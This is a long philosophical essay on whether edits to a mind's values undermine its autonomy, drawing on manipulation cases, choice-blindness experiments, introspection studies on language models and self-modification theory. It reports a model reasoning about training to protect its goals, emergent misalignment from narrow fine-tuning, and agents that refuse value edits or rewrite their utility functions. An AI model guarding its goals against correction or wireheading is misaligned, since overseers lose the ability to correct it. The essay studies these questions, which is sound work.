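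In other cases, nobody designs the change. Natalie is as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values in the same way, and she too kills her neighbour. Some philosophers explain Sally's innocence by what the psychologists did or intended. Natalie's case is a problem for them because nobody intended her change. De Marco and Cyr call cases like hers, in which a natural force makes the change, the typical problem cases for such views. A bypassing test treats Sally and Natalie alike, because neither woman's capacities played any part in the change. Xiaofei Liu has argued that these cases count against bypassing tests too, and De Marco has defended the tests against him. Mele's four conditions, as worded, don't cover Natalie because they mention manipulation, but they don't imply that she is responsible either.

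For an upload, the equivalent of the storm is a corrupted file. It seems right that a historical test should catch this, since the damage is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

The test may also apply to too many cases. Some new parents and religious converts report radical changes in their values that they neither foresaw nor controlled, and defenders of the hard line point out that we still hold them responsible. One answer is that the parent's capacities were operating during the change, even though the parent didn't control it. A new mother's values change as she looks after the baby, and she can notice when one of them misleads her. This distinguishes her from Natalie only in degree, and a conversion in a single afternoon falls somewhere between the two cases.

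### Whether prior consent cures bypassing

Nobody asked Sally for permission to change her values. Suppose instead that she is an uploaded novelist who installs Chuck's values herself, because she wants to understand what it is like to be a murderer. She plans to remove them at six o'clock.

Every edit bypasses the mind's capacities in one sense. Software removed Ines's craving, so she didn't overcome it by resisting drinks or thinking about it. If that were enough to make the result not her own, no edit could pass. But she did use her capacities when she considered the edit and chose it. Mele's third condition allows for this, because it applies only to manipulation without the person's consent. Sally the novelist consented, so the condition doesn't excuse her.

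Her consent is flawed, however. She had approved of having Chuck's values for an afternoon, but at six o'clock she no longer wants to remove them. The change became permanent because she had left the second half of the plan to E′. When an edit changes the endorsing attitudes, an accurate prediction has to cover what the new attitudes will lead the mind to do, including about the edit itself. If the kind Sally had seen such a prediction, she would surely have refused.

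Sometimes a mind can't get a prediction that good. Cyr discusses Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", whose narrator, Mark, has been unable to feel pleasure for nearly two decades because of brain damage. He accepts an implant based on the neural records of 4,000 dead men without knowing what it will be like. At first he loves all music equally. His doctor then gives him software that can adjust what he enjoys, and he uses it to make himself crave fruit and, later, to fall in love with a customer in the bookshop where he works. He worries that he isn't really the one who chose her. She eventually leaves him because she doesn't want to continue a relationship with 4,000 dead men.

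Mark agreed to the implant but couldn't judge the tastes it would give him, and his ability to judge was damaged. Insisting on better consent and leaving him ill would still have been cruel. A rule that no mind may change its endorsing attitudes without a full forecast of the results would protect Sally, but it would also have denied Mark the implant.

Consent can also go out of date. *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Matheson, 2023) begins with the case of Jill. She takes a pill that will soon make her flail her arms in a zombie-like state, and then she walks into a china shop. When the pill takes effect she can't stop herself, but most philosophers hold her fully responsible for the breakage. Some trace her responsibility to taking the pill. Others say taking the pill and smashing the china are parts of one long action, like planting a bomb and blowing up a bridge.

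Matheson's own example is Tracy, a nasty twenty-five-year-old neuroscientist who thinks a man called George has cheated her out of a job. She wants to kill him when he has the most to lose. In case she changes her mind, she builds a machine that in fifty years will give her an irresistible desire to kill him. She then erases her memory of building it, which also removes her memory of the supposed wrong. Over the next ten years she becomes a good person. She meets George again, marries him, and has children and grandchildren with him. When she is seventy-five, the machine activates and she kills him.

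The young Tracy consented to the edit and foresaw the killing, though not the marriage. Matheson still thinks the old Tracy has at least a partial excuse. She is the same person by the leading theories of personal identity, but she shares none of the attitudes that led to the plan, so it is as if somebody else had manipulated her. Her earlier consent no longer reflected her attitudes, whereas Jill's still did when the pill worked, because Jill's character hadn't changed in the minute after she took it.

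Structural and historical tests give opposite results for Tracy and the original Sally. Tracy agreed to the edit, so her desire passes a historical test, but it fails a structural one because at seventy-five it clashes with everything she cares about. Sally's desire passes a structural test but fails a historical one because she never agreed to it. A mind that used only one test would miss one of these cases.

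When a mind edits itself, consent seems to remove the objection to bypassing only if the mind endorsed an accurate description of the edit and its endorsing attitudes hadn't changed much by the time the edit took effect. This is very close to prior endorsement, so for these edits a bypassing test that allows for consent adds little to the endorsement check except a requirement that the approval be recent.

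### When the judge was also edited

Christman's test has a different problem. It depends on whether a person would have resisted the process if they had attended to it, but for a sudden edit, "a person" could mean the person before the edit or the person after it. Sally would have fought the psychologists before the edit, but afterwards she might read their notes with interest and be glad they did it.

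Sally might still fail the test. Chuck values doing as he pleases, and someone with his values could resent strangers who altered her mind without asking, even if she likes the result. But thorough psychologists would make a small addition to the edit so that she is indifferent to how she got her values, and she would then pass.

Christman's other conditions help less than they seem to. The psychologists didn't make Sally drowsy or confused, and she reflects as well as she ever did. Every change of values, including the changes people learn from, takes away some considerations that used to count, so we can't say that erasing her kindness inhibited her reflection just because it left her with less to reflect with.

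A more promising approach is to ask the person as they were just before each change. When Oskar slowly came to give some weight to his anger, he could have resisted the next step at each stage and didn't. With a sudden edit, only the person who existed before it could have resisted. On this reading, the test is a weak form of prior endorsement that requires only a lack of resistance. If the edited person is the judge, the test becomes a form of later endorsement, but of the process instead of the result.

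Fischer and Ravizza's account is easier to apply to a self-editing mind. An upload that had edited itself many times would have plenty of evidence that people resent what it does after an edit. It could take responsibility for its habit of editing, as drinkers can take responsibility for what they do when drunk. But it could also escape responsibility by giving itself Phil's original belief that nobody deserves blame, because it would then no longer see itself as a fair target for resentment. To hold it responsible for what it did next, we would have to trace its responsibility back to the edit, as we do with Jill.

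### Four edits and three checks

Suppose Oskar, in a rage, makes one of four edits without consulting his policy about revenge. He can strengthen the desire for revenge, replace the policy with one of giving revenge great weight, do both, or do both and erase his memory of the edit. He makes the edit himself, but without approving it through his endorsing attitudes. The historical test in this table is a bypassing test, which an edit passes only if the mind approved it in advance through its endorsing attitudes.

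| Edit | Prior endorsement | Later endorsement | Historical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Upper level only | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Both levels | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Both levels, memory of the edit erased | Fails | Passes if someone tells him about the edit | Fails, but he can't tell from memory |

After the first edit, Oskar wakes up with a stronger desire but still has his policy of ignoring it, so he can see that something has gone wrong and correct it. The second edit removes the policy he would have used to object. His other values might still reveal the edit. If he cares about honesty, for instance, he may be uneasy about writing a vicious reference, so the "passes" in the table assume that the edit was thorough enough to deal with those values. The third edit adds a desire that suits the new policy. After the fourth, Oskar approves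 of who he is, but he can't approve of the edit because he doesn't know it happened.

Prior endorsement gives the same result in every row because Oskar would have judged the proposal before anything changed. This is its great advantage, but he has to carry out the check, and in a rage he didn't. The historical test gives the same results because its exception for consent depends on the same approval. The historical test can also reveal the problem afterwards, since someone with a record of the edit and of whether Oskar approved it can discover that his new values are counterfeit even when he can't tell.

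### Responsibility and danger

The philosophers who wrote about Sally mostly wanted to know whether she deserves blame. De Marco and Cyr note Fischer's suggestion that our reaction to such cases is about autonomy rather than blame, and that someone can be responsible without being autonomous. An upload deciding how to protect its values has more reason to care about autonomy than about blame. George would care about neither, because Sally is dangerous to him even if a historical test shows that she is innocent.

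Gary Watson's discussion of a real murderer, Robert Alton Harris, shows that how much we blame someone can differ greatly from how dangerous he is. Harris killed two boys with astonishing callousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson first described the crime and then Harris's life, which had consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty and detention. Readers who learn about that life often become ambivalent about blaming him, although nothing they have learned makes him less dangerous.

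If the psychologists instead give Chuck Sally's values, he does charitable things that would have been unthinkable for him the day before. Many people think he deserves no credit for them, and by a bypassing test the kindness isn't his own, but his neighbours are much better off. So an edit can fail a historical test and still make a mind safer. Chuck's original campaign against his own reservations made him more dangerous, even though nobody else interfered.

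Responsibility could still affect safety by giving a mind a reason to be careful before an edit. Matheson thinks resentment no longer fits the older Tracy, because it is partly a response to attitudes she no longer has. But he thinks she still owes people an apology for what she set in motion at twenty-five, since duties can outlast the character of the person who incurred them. Her duty to reform has lapsed, because she has nothing left to reform. A careful upload might therefore hesitate to leave its later self with such duties. The young Tracy probably wouldn't have been deterred, since she was willing to make her later self a murderer.

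History matters to safety mainly as evidence. Sally's long record of kindness gave George good reason to trust her, but the edit immediately made that record worthless. Chuck's terrible record would be just as out of date after he received her values, though his neighbours would be wise to wait for a new record before trusting him. A historical test can show that a mind's past behaviour no longer predicts what it will do, but someone still has to check whether the new values are good.

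## Whether a mind can notice that its endorsement has been altered

If Oskar rewrites his policy about revenge and erases his memory of doing so, he might still sense that something is wrong. Sally was surprised to find that she wanted to kill George. If she had trusted her surprise more than her new values, she might have called a doctor instead. The endorsement check would be more useful if tampering usually left a feeling like that and people acted on it.

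No one has changed a person's values overnight to test whether they would notice. The nearest evidence comes from psychologists who secretly changed people's answers to moral and political questions, and from AI researchers who changed the internal states of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude.

### People who defended the opposite view

In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers ask people to choose something, secretly swap it for another option, and then ask them to explain their choice. In the first one, published in 2005, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes showed them the other photograph as their choice. Participants pointed out only 13% of the swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

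Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a similar trick on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these people, 81 rated general principles, such as that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The other 79 rated issues from the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be free to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

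A lightly glued slip of paper on the first page carried some of the statements and covered versions with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were next to the opposite statements.

The experimenter asked participants to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and to explain each one. Someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to have supported it. Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed news issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters then judged the explanations without knowing the original answers. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their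 original view.

Many of these opinions were strong. People noticed more reversals when their ratings were extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else, so an upload's confidence in its own convictions may be a poor predictor of how well it would notice tampering.

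Almost none of the people who noticed a reversal suspected a trick. They thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. An upload could similarly notice that one of its attitudes looks odd, blame its own carelessness, and never check whether someone had changed it.

### How long the changes last

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, followed people for a week. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people rated 12 political proposals from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The tablet then moved two of their answers across the midpoint, and an experimenter went through those two and two unaltered answers with them. Half the participants only had to confirm what the screen showed, while the others also had to give reasons. All of them could change an answer. Participants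 accepted about half of the false answers in both experiments.

A few minutes later, participants rated the same proposals on paper. Where they had accepted a false answer, 73% of the new ratings in the first experiment and 67% in the second were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original. After a week, 41% and 47% still were, compared with 12% and 17% of the ratings for unaltered answers.

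These figures may exaggerate the effect, because people mostly accepted false answers about opinions they held less confidently, and such opinions might drift more anyway, though Strandberg and colleagues found little sign that they did. A safer comparison covers all the altered answers, including those people corrected, because chance determined which answers the tablet altered. By this measure, a week later the opinions with altered answers had moved about 5 points further towards the false answer than the unaltered ones in the first experiment, and about 7 points further in the second. This is a modest change on a 100-point scale, though it came from a single conversation.

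Giving reasons made the change larger. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who had explained it shifted about 50% more than those who had only confirmed it, and almost twice as much after a week. In the second experiment, even people who eventually corrected a false answer moved further towards it the longer they had talked about it. This is awkward for reflective endorsement, because if a mind starts out mistaken about what it values, thinking up reasons can entrench the mistake.

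A false record can also change a person's memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it, and the researchers then falsified some of their answers. When participants accepted a false answer, 68% of their later reports of what they had seen moved towards it. So a person who checks a suspicious record against memory may be relying on a memory that the record has already changed.

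### Whether people really fail to notice

How much people notice varies widely between studies. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) found that participants detected at most 22% of the changes to their political answers during a Swedish election campaign. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the changes in one experiment and 41% in another.

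Lasting effects don't always appear. Strandberg and colleagues mention an earlier study of faces in which preferences shifted at first but were back to normal after a week. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in how people in Argentina intended to vote, unlike in Sweden. The Argentine participants were also less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, even when they hadn't reported anything wrong.

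That loss of confidence suggests that participants had registered the change at some level. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* makes a stronger case for this. Pupils widened more when the researchers had swapped the outcome, whether or not participants reported the swap. On this reading, people do detect the changes but hesitate to mention them, perhaps for social reasons. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. People can reasonably assume that a competent experimenter has kept track of their answers.

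Strandberg and colleagues still found shifted opinions a week later, on a new paper survey, so hesitation probably isn't the whole explanation. Some participants may have been trying to look consistent, but two cinema tickets were a small incentive to keep that up for a week.

If the critics are right, people are less blind than the early experiments suggested, but this helps the endorsement check only a little. A reaction that widens someone's pupils but never affects what they say won't stop them from approving an edit. However, an upload's friends might be able to monitor its emulated brain for the same kind of reaction and ask it to think again.

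### A false record and a changed value

Choice-blindness experiments change the record of an attitude and at first leave the attitude itself alone. An edit to a mind's endorsing attitudes does the reverse. Sally's values have changed, but her diary still describes a kind woman.

This leaves Sally worse off than the people in the park, who still had at least a trace of their original opinion to compare with what was on the page. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that their own participants' later ratings were a compromise between such a trace and the false answer. Sally has no trace of her kindness left. If people miss about half the changes when they still have their original opinion, a thorough edit should be harder to notice from the inside.

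But an opinion about school policy may be connected to little else in someone's life. Oskar's policy about revenge shaped his plans and friendships for years, so replacing it would create many more inconsistencies for him to notice. Strandberg and colleagues leave personal values to future research and cite evidence that some values change only slowly, around major life events, or not at all. It would therefore be rash to conclude that half of all people would accept a reversed value.

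But the experiments weaken Watson's test of what people would defend in a cool moment. The people in the park were calm and, as far as anyone could tell, sincere, and many gave a good defence of an opinion they hadn't held ten minutes earlier. Ines's ability to argue fluently for a value is therefore weak evidence that she held it yesterday.

### Planted concepts in language models

In language models, researchers can change the internal state itself. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, and certain patterns in them correspond to specific concepts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted such patterns in several versions of Anthropic's model Claude.

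One of these experiments resembles a test of endorsement. Claude read a sentence and gave the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that. Normally Claude called the word an accident. If Lindsey had planted the pattern for "bread" while Claude was processing the sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Planting the pattern for a different word had less effect, and planting the right pattern after the forced answer had no similar effect. Claude's reply therefore seems to have depended partly on a record of its earlier internal state. Checking such a record is a sensible way to find out whether you meant something, but someone who can alter the record can change the result.

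In another experiment, Lindsey told Claude that researchers might plant a thought and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials with no planted concept. When Lindsey gave no warning and asked only whether anything unusual was going on, only 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept. The second result is more relevant to tampering, since someone who tampers with a model is unlikely to warn it.

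Other studies, including *Latent Introspection* (2026), have found the same basic effect in models that anyone can download. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the ability appeared only after the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. Suppressing the activity that makes one model refuse requests raised its detection rate from 11% to 64% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7%, so models may be able to detect more than they normally report. But the result also means that an edit can change how well a model detects edits, and someone tampering with the model would want to weaken that ability.

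Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting interference specifically. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations untouched. Two models that had done well on Lindsey's test often reported a planted thought in these trials too. Even when the models had a separate option for reporting manipulation through text, they couldn't reliably tell such manipulation from a planted concept. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual.

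A general alarm of that kind would still be useful. But a planted word is unusual only compared with the rest of the conversation, so a new value that affected everything a mind thought might not stand out at all.

Training on a narrow task can change the values a model expresses more broadly. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff trained GPT-4.1 models on similar code or on 800 wrong trivia answers, and asked them to rate their own harmfulness from 0 to 1. The ratings rose from almost zero to 0.36 after the code and 0.62 after the trivia, then fell to 0.23 and 0.14 respectively when the researchers retrained the models on correct examples.

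The models described their new values fairly accurately, but nobody asked them whether those values had changed. The researchers knew about the change because they compared answers from before and after retraining. Some of the smaller models rated themselves nearly harmless after retraining while still giving many harmful answers. Before-and-after comparisons need to include a wide range of questions because the damage varies from one question to the next, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

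Anthropic has a similar problem when Claude approves of the values it was given. The company trains Claude on a constitution, which describes the character Anthropic hopes Claude will have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that this training shapes Claude's endorsement of the document, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it has got things right. It also asked to hear where Claude disagrees. Claude's disagreement is probably more informative than its approval, because the training encourages approval.

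### What feelings and records add to the check

Suppose Oskar thinks there is a 10% chance that someone tampered with his values last night. To get a rough idea of what a weak inner alarm is worth, we can give him one as good as Claude's, which goes off in 20% of the cases where there was tampering. This morning he feels nothing strange. If the alarm never goes off by mistake, the probability of tampering is now

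(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08.

Feeling normal has hardly reassured him. If the alarm does go off, its value depends on how often it is wrong. A hundred trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and at that rate the probability would be

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.03) ≈ 0.43.

That is easily enough to justify postponing further edits. So introspection can give a mind a reason to stop, but feeling nothing strange is a poor reason to go ahead.

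A record kept outside the mind can reveal changes that the mind doesn't notice. Oskar could write down how he would handle a hundred difficult situations, with his reasons, and answer the same questions again every month. An edit that made him love revenge would leave his earlier answers unchanged, so he could compare them with his new ones. He could also keep a log of his edits, which a historical test would require anyway, or compare himself with a saved copy.

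But the record has to be stored where neither intruders nor Oskar himself, after an edit, can alter it. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that people work out what they think partly from the answers they believe they gave. Someone who forged Oskar's March answers could then shift his values without touching his brain, and asking him to explain those answers would strengthen the shift. A genuine record can show Oskar that he has changed, but he may still decide that he used to be naive.

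Neither people nor language models are a close match for uploads. A faithful emulation of a human brain would presumably be as prone to choice blindness as the original, but choice-blindness experiments don't involve edits to the brain. The experiments on models do directly change internal states, but models work very differently from brains and have learned from human writing how people talk about introspection. Most of the planted concepts were also single words that lasted for one exchange. An upload might be better than either group at noticing a clumsy edit that left old habits clashing with its new values, and worse at noticing a precise one.

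## Chains of approved edits and values that approve of themselves

Oskar's monthly questionnaire would probably expose an overnight rewrite, but it could miss a slow one. If he compares each month's answers only with the previous month's, he may see a trivial difference each time and still be a very different man after a few years. The endorsement check has the same weakness, because the mind that judges each new edit has already been changed by the earlier ones.

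### Approval doesn't carry down a chain

Let E(u, v) be true when a mind with values u approves of becoming a mind with values v, where "values" covers all of a mind's endorsing attitudes. The endorsement check lets a mind move from u to v whenever E(u, v) is true. If E(v, w) is also true, the mind can then move from v to w, even if E(u, w) is false.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from a to b and from b to c, it also holds from a to c. "Taller than" is transitive, because if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. "Would lend a car to" isn't, because Ann might lend her car to Ben, and Ben might lend his to Carl, although Ann wouldn't lend hers to Carl. E isn't transitive either. The approval of v comes from u and the approval of w comes from v, so it doesn't follow that u approves of w.

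This can happen without anyone being irrational, because each judgement in a chain of edits belongs to a different stage of the mind, and every stage can be consistent. If one person preferred v to u, w to v and u to w, something would be wrong with her preferences, because she would want to swap whichever one she had.

### Desire surfing

Suber calls one kind of chain "desire surfing". A machine wants A and revises its code to get it, but as a side effect comes to want B. It then revises its code to get B, and comes to want C. He sees no reason why the series couldn't continue indefinitely, or why every desire along the way should be harmless, or acceptable by the machine's earlier standards. One of his machines looks for the secret of joy and decides, like some Greek sages, that tranquillity is better, which he counts as learning. Another hopes to become less narcissistic and more considerate,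 but ends up wanting to get its way at other people's expense, even through violence.

If the machine harms others, they may stop it. But if it has only turned itself into something its earlier self would have abhorred, and it consented to each step, Suber thinks that "much of our basis for condemning the outcome has evaporated". The machine agreed to pursue A until B seemed better, and then agreed to pursue B until C did. Intervening would let an earlier decision override a later one, although the later mind was just as competent to decide.

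He allows an exception in a note. If B seems better only because the machine modified itself clumsily while pursuing A, its consent to pursue B may rest on a mistake or something like coercion.

This exception may cover far more than Suber intended. In his general description, every new desire is a side effect of code that the machine wrote for another purpose. The machine that wanted A approved the revisions as a means to A and did not plan to want B. Likewise, the narcissistic machine never considered whether to become violent. If valid consent requires an accurate description of the edit, as it did for Sally the novelist, then most desire surfing falls under the exception. Consent is clearly valid only when the machine foresaw the new desire and approved of acquiring it.

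Even when the machine foresees everything one step ahead, no single self has agreed to the whole series of edits. The first self agreed to v, and the second agreed to w. Suber could reply that nobody has a complaint, since the final self is content. People don't usually think an accountant has a reason to resign because she was horrified as a teenager by the idea of becoming one.

That reply works better for outsiders than for the mind itself. Suber asked when outsiders may interfere, and a series of competent decisions is a good reason for them not to. But a mind that hasn't made the first edit still has to decide whether to start. It still has its original values, and if it would condemn the likely end of the chain by those values, it has a reason to refuse the first edit.

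### Pills that work as described

In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, the trouble comes from side effects. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2012) describes a chain without any. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, even for a million dollars, because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die. Then he is offered a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. This looks like a good deal, because with 99% of his reluctance left he still won't kill anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity.

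Gandhi gets the same offer again after each pill. On reflection, the original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills, because 95% of his pacifism is the lowest level at which he can be sure of keeping to his ideals. But 95%-Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism. Suppose each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming at most 5% more murderous than he already is. Then E(100, 95) and E(95, 90) are both true, E(100, 90) is false, and the chain ends with Gandhi on a killing spree in Delhi.

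Each pill works exactly as labeled, and each successive version of Gandhi understands what he is taking, so Suber's exception for botched edits doesn't apply. If consent to each step ever removes the grounds for complaint, it should do so here, at least until Gandhi starts killing people.

Alexander's other example is about playing the computer game *Civilization*. He plans to stop at midnight because he has work the next day. At midnight he cares a great deal about the next ten minutes and much less about anything later, so he plays for ten more. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he is still playing at sunrise. The passing of time changes his priorities, as the pills change Gandhi's. But by the next afternoon he will probably have his ordinary priorities back and regret the night. Gandhi's old priorities never return, so he doesn't come to regret the change and can't learn from that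 regret.

The philosopher Warren Quinn had described a similar slope in "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and every time he turns it up by one he gets $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so at each one he prefers to turn the dial up and take the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million, but he is in so much pain that he would return all the money to have the device switched off.

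The self-torturer's preferences are intransitive, but his attitude to pain never changes, so at 1,000 he can see that he went too far. Quinn's case shows how small steps can mislead someone whose values are fixed. In Alexander's case, the steps also worsen the values Gandhi uses to judge them, and by the end of the chain he thinks the pills were a good idea.

Refusing the first step would also be odd in both cases. *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016) points out that money matters less the more of it someone has, so a few turns of the dial may be worth taking even if many aren't. The post removes this complication by replacing the money with a burst of euphoria that soon fades, while the extra pain lasts for life. Gandhi's offers are more like the original version, because the first million dollars could go to the charity that needs it most and the first pill does the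 least damage.

Quinn answered that the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it. He thought that a person should still follow a reasonable plan if they had correctly anticipated everything that happened later, including what they would prefer then. A self-torturer who had planned to stop at 20 could see why he should stop when he got there, because he would still hate pain. It is less clear why 95%-Gandhi should defer to a plan based on a stronger pacifism than his own.

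Alexander suggests that Gandhi build a "Schelling fence". A Schelling point is an arbitrary point that people treat as a dividing line, and a fence is a commitment not to cross it. The original Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. 95%-Gandhi would like to move the fence to 90%, but then he would lose his possessions. The fence works because the pills reduce only his reluctance to murder. He still cares about his possessions, and presumably about keeping his word. A pill that also made him care less about these things would make the fence less effective.

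A chain can go wrong without any bribes. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines starting with a wish to be more altruistic. Each later version of him cares about a wider range of things, until the seventh values objects in general and wants to destroy all life because living things destroy objects. Armstrong doesn't count it in these values' favor that they developed from his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values. If he knew where the path led, he would choose a different one, even though this one began with something he wanted.

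However, a child who learned she would one day care more about work than play might say the same, and a committed racist might refuse any path that ended in respect for everyone. The original self can compare the final values with its own, but it may be wrong about which are better.

### Fifty cuts of 3%

Suppose an upload named Nadia answers calls for a crisis line. Other people's distress exhausts her, and she works out that a 3% cut in her concern for others would make the job easier without making her noticeably worse at it. She approves the cut. The edited Nadia is still tired and approves another 3%. Each version accepts a 3% cut from its own level but would refuse a larger one. After n edits, 0.97ⁿ of her original concern remains.

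| Edits | Concern remaining | Loss in the latest edit | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 3% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 3% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 3% | 26.3% |
| 23 | 49.6% | 3% | 50.4% |
| 50 | 21.8% | 3% | 78.2% |

The endorsement check depends only on the third column, which never changes. After 50 approved edits, Nadia has about 22% of her original concern for others.

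The original Nadia has a reason to object to this if the harm grows faster than the relief. At 97%, she still notices when a caller is in danger, but at 22% she may not bother to ask. Gandhi's pills follow the same pattern, since a slight loss of reluctance changes nothing he does and a large one gets people killed. The number of cuts needn't be a reason to object by itself. If every cut did the same small amount of harm and brought her the same relief, she might consider 50 cuts as worthwhile as one.

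An added rule could compare every proposed version with the original Nadia and allow a total loss of at most 10%. The first three edits would pass, with total losses of 3%, 5.9% and 8.7%. The fourth would bring the total to 11.5%, so the chain would stop at about 91%.

Making the edits smaller doesn't get around this rule. If Nadia cut her concern by only 0.1% at a time, each step would look even more harmless and she could make 105 of them, but she would still have to stop at about 90% of her original concern. She could get around the rule by replacing the "original" with her current version every year. She could then make three of the larger cuts each year and finish all 50 within 17 years.

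Nadia could also follow the rule and still defeat its purpose. Concern for others has several parts, so she might care less about strangers and more about her colleagues, and report that the total was unchanged. Or she might edit her idea of who counts as "others" until it left out most of the people who call. A comparison with the original Nadia therefore has to use the original's understanding of concern for others, and preferably her verdicts on particular cases, like the hundred difficult situations in Oskar's questionnaire.

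A rule that limits change to 10% in either direction would also limit improvement. Suppose another upload starts out as callous as Nadia is after her 50th edit and wants to improve by 3% at a time. The rule would stop him after three edits too. Limiting only losses of concern would let him continue, but someone who writes the rule that way has already decided that concern for others is good, and the endorsement check was supposed to leave such judgements to the mind itself. Since the fourth Nadia would gladly drop the limit, someone or something also has to enforce it.

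### Minds that keep the values they have

Gandhi and Nadia change too readily. Another kind of mind might refuse to change its values at all, and in 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that highly capable minds will tend to be like this. Suppose a mind wants to win at chess and considers an edit that would make it want something else. It predicts that its later self would pursue the new goal and win fewer games. It judges that outcome by the values it has now, so it rejects the edit. Because keeping the goal helps the mind achieve it, the argument doesn't require the mind to be sentimental about its identity.

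Language models may already do some reasoning of this kind. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of the AI safety lab Apollo Research report that the model sometimes considers, without prompting, how its actions in training will shape future models, apparently to protect goals it thinks its developers want.

Omohundro's argument depends on how a mind evaluates its future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which kinds of agent it applies to. Their agents have a utility function, which gives every situation a score between 0 and 1. An agent tries to maximise the total of its future scores, but counts later ones for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each step counts for 90% of the one before. A perfect score at every step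 then adds up to

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

At every step the agent can also rewrite its utility function, or the policy by which it chooses its actions.

One of their examples is a chess program that enters its moves as text. It finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program expects an average score of 0.6 if it leaves itself alone, for a total of 6. After the edit it would have no reason to prefer one move over another, and its old utility function would give the results an average score of only 0.1, for a total of 1.

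Everitt and colleagues distinguish three agents by how they would assess the edit. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever values it will have then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present values but predicts the future as if its present self would keep choosing every action. A "realistic" agent also uses its present values but predicts what its edited self would do.

| Agent | Total if it keeps its values | Total if it makes the edit | Result |
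|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to values that any outcome satisfies is always optimal. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving a perfect score. An ignorant agent is indifferent between editing itself and leaving itself alone, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only edits that are harmless by its original values.

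The proof for the realistic agent starts with an edit that would produce a mind that responds worse, by the agent's present values, to some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least some chance of occurring, so it expects the edit to lead to a strictly worse future than no edit would, and it rejects the edit. Any mind it does become must therefore choose as well as the original would have. Those choices include further edits, so the same reasoning applies to every later edit. The guarantee covers only situations that actually arise, so an edited mind might still act terribly in a situation it will never be in.

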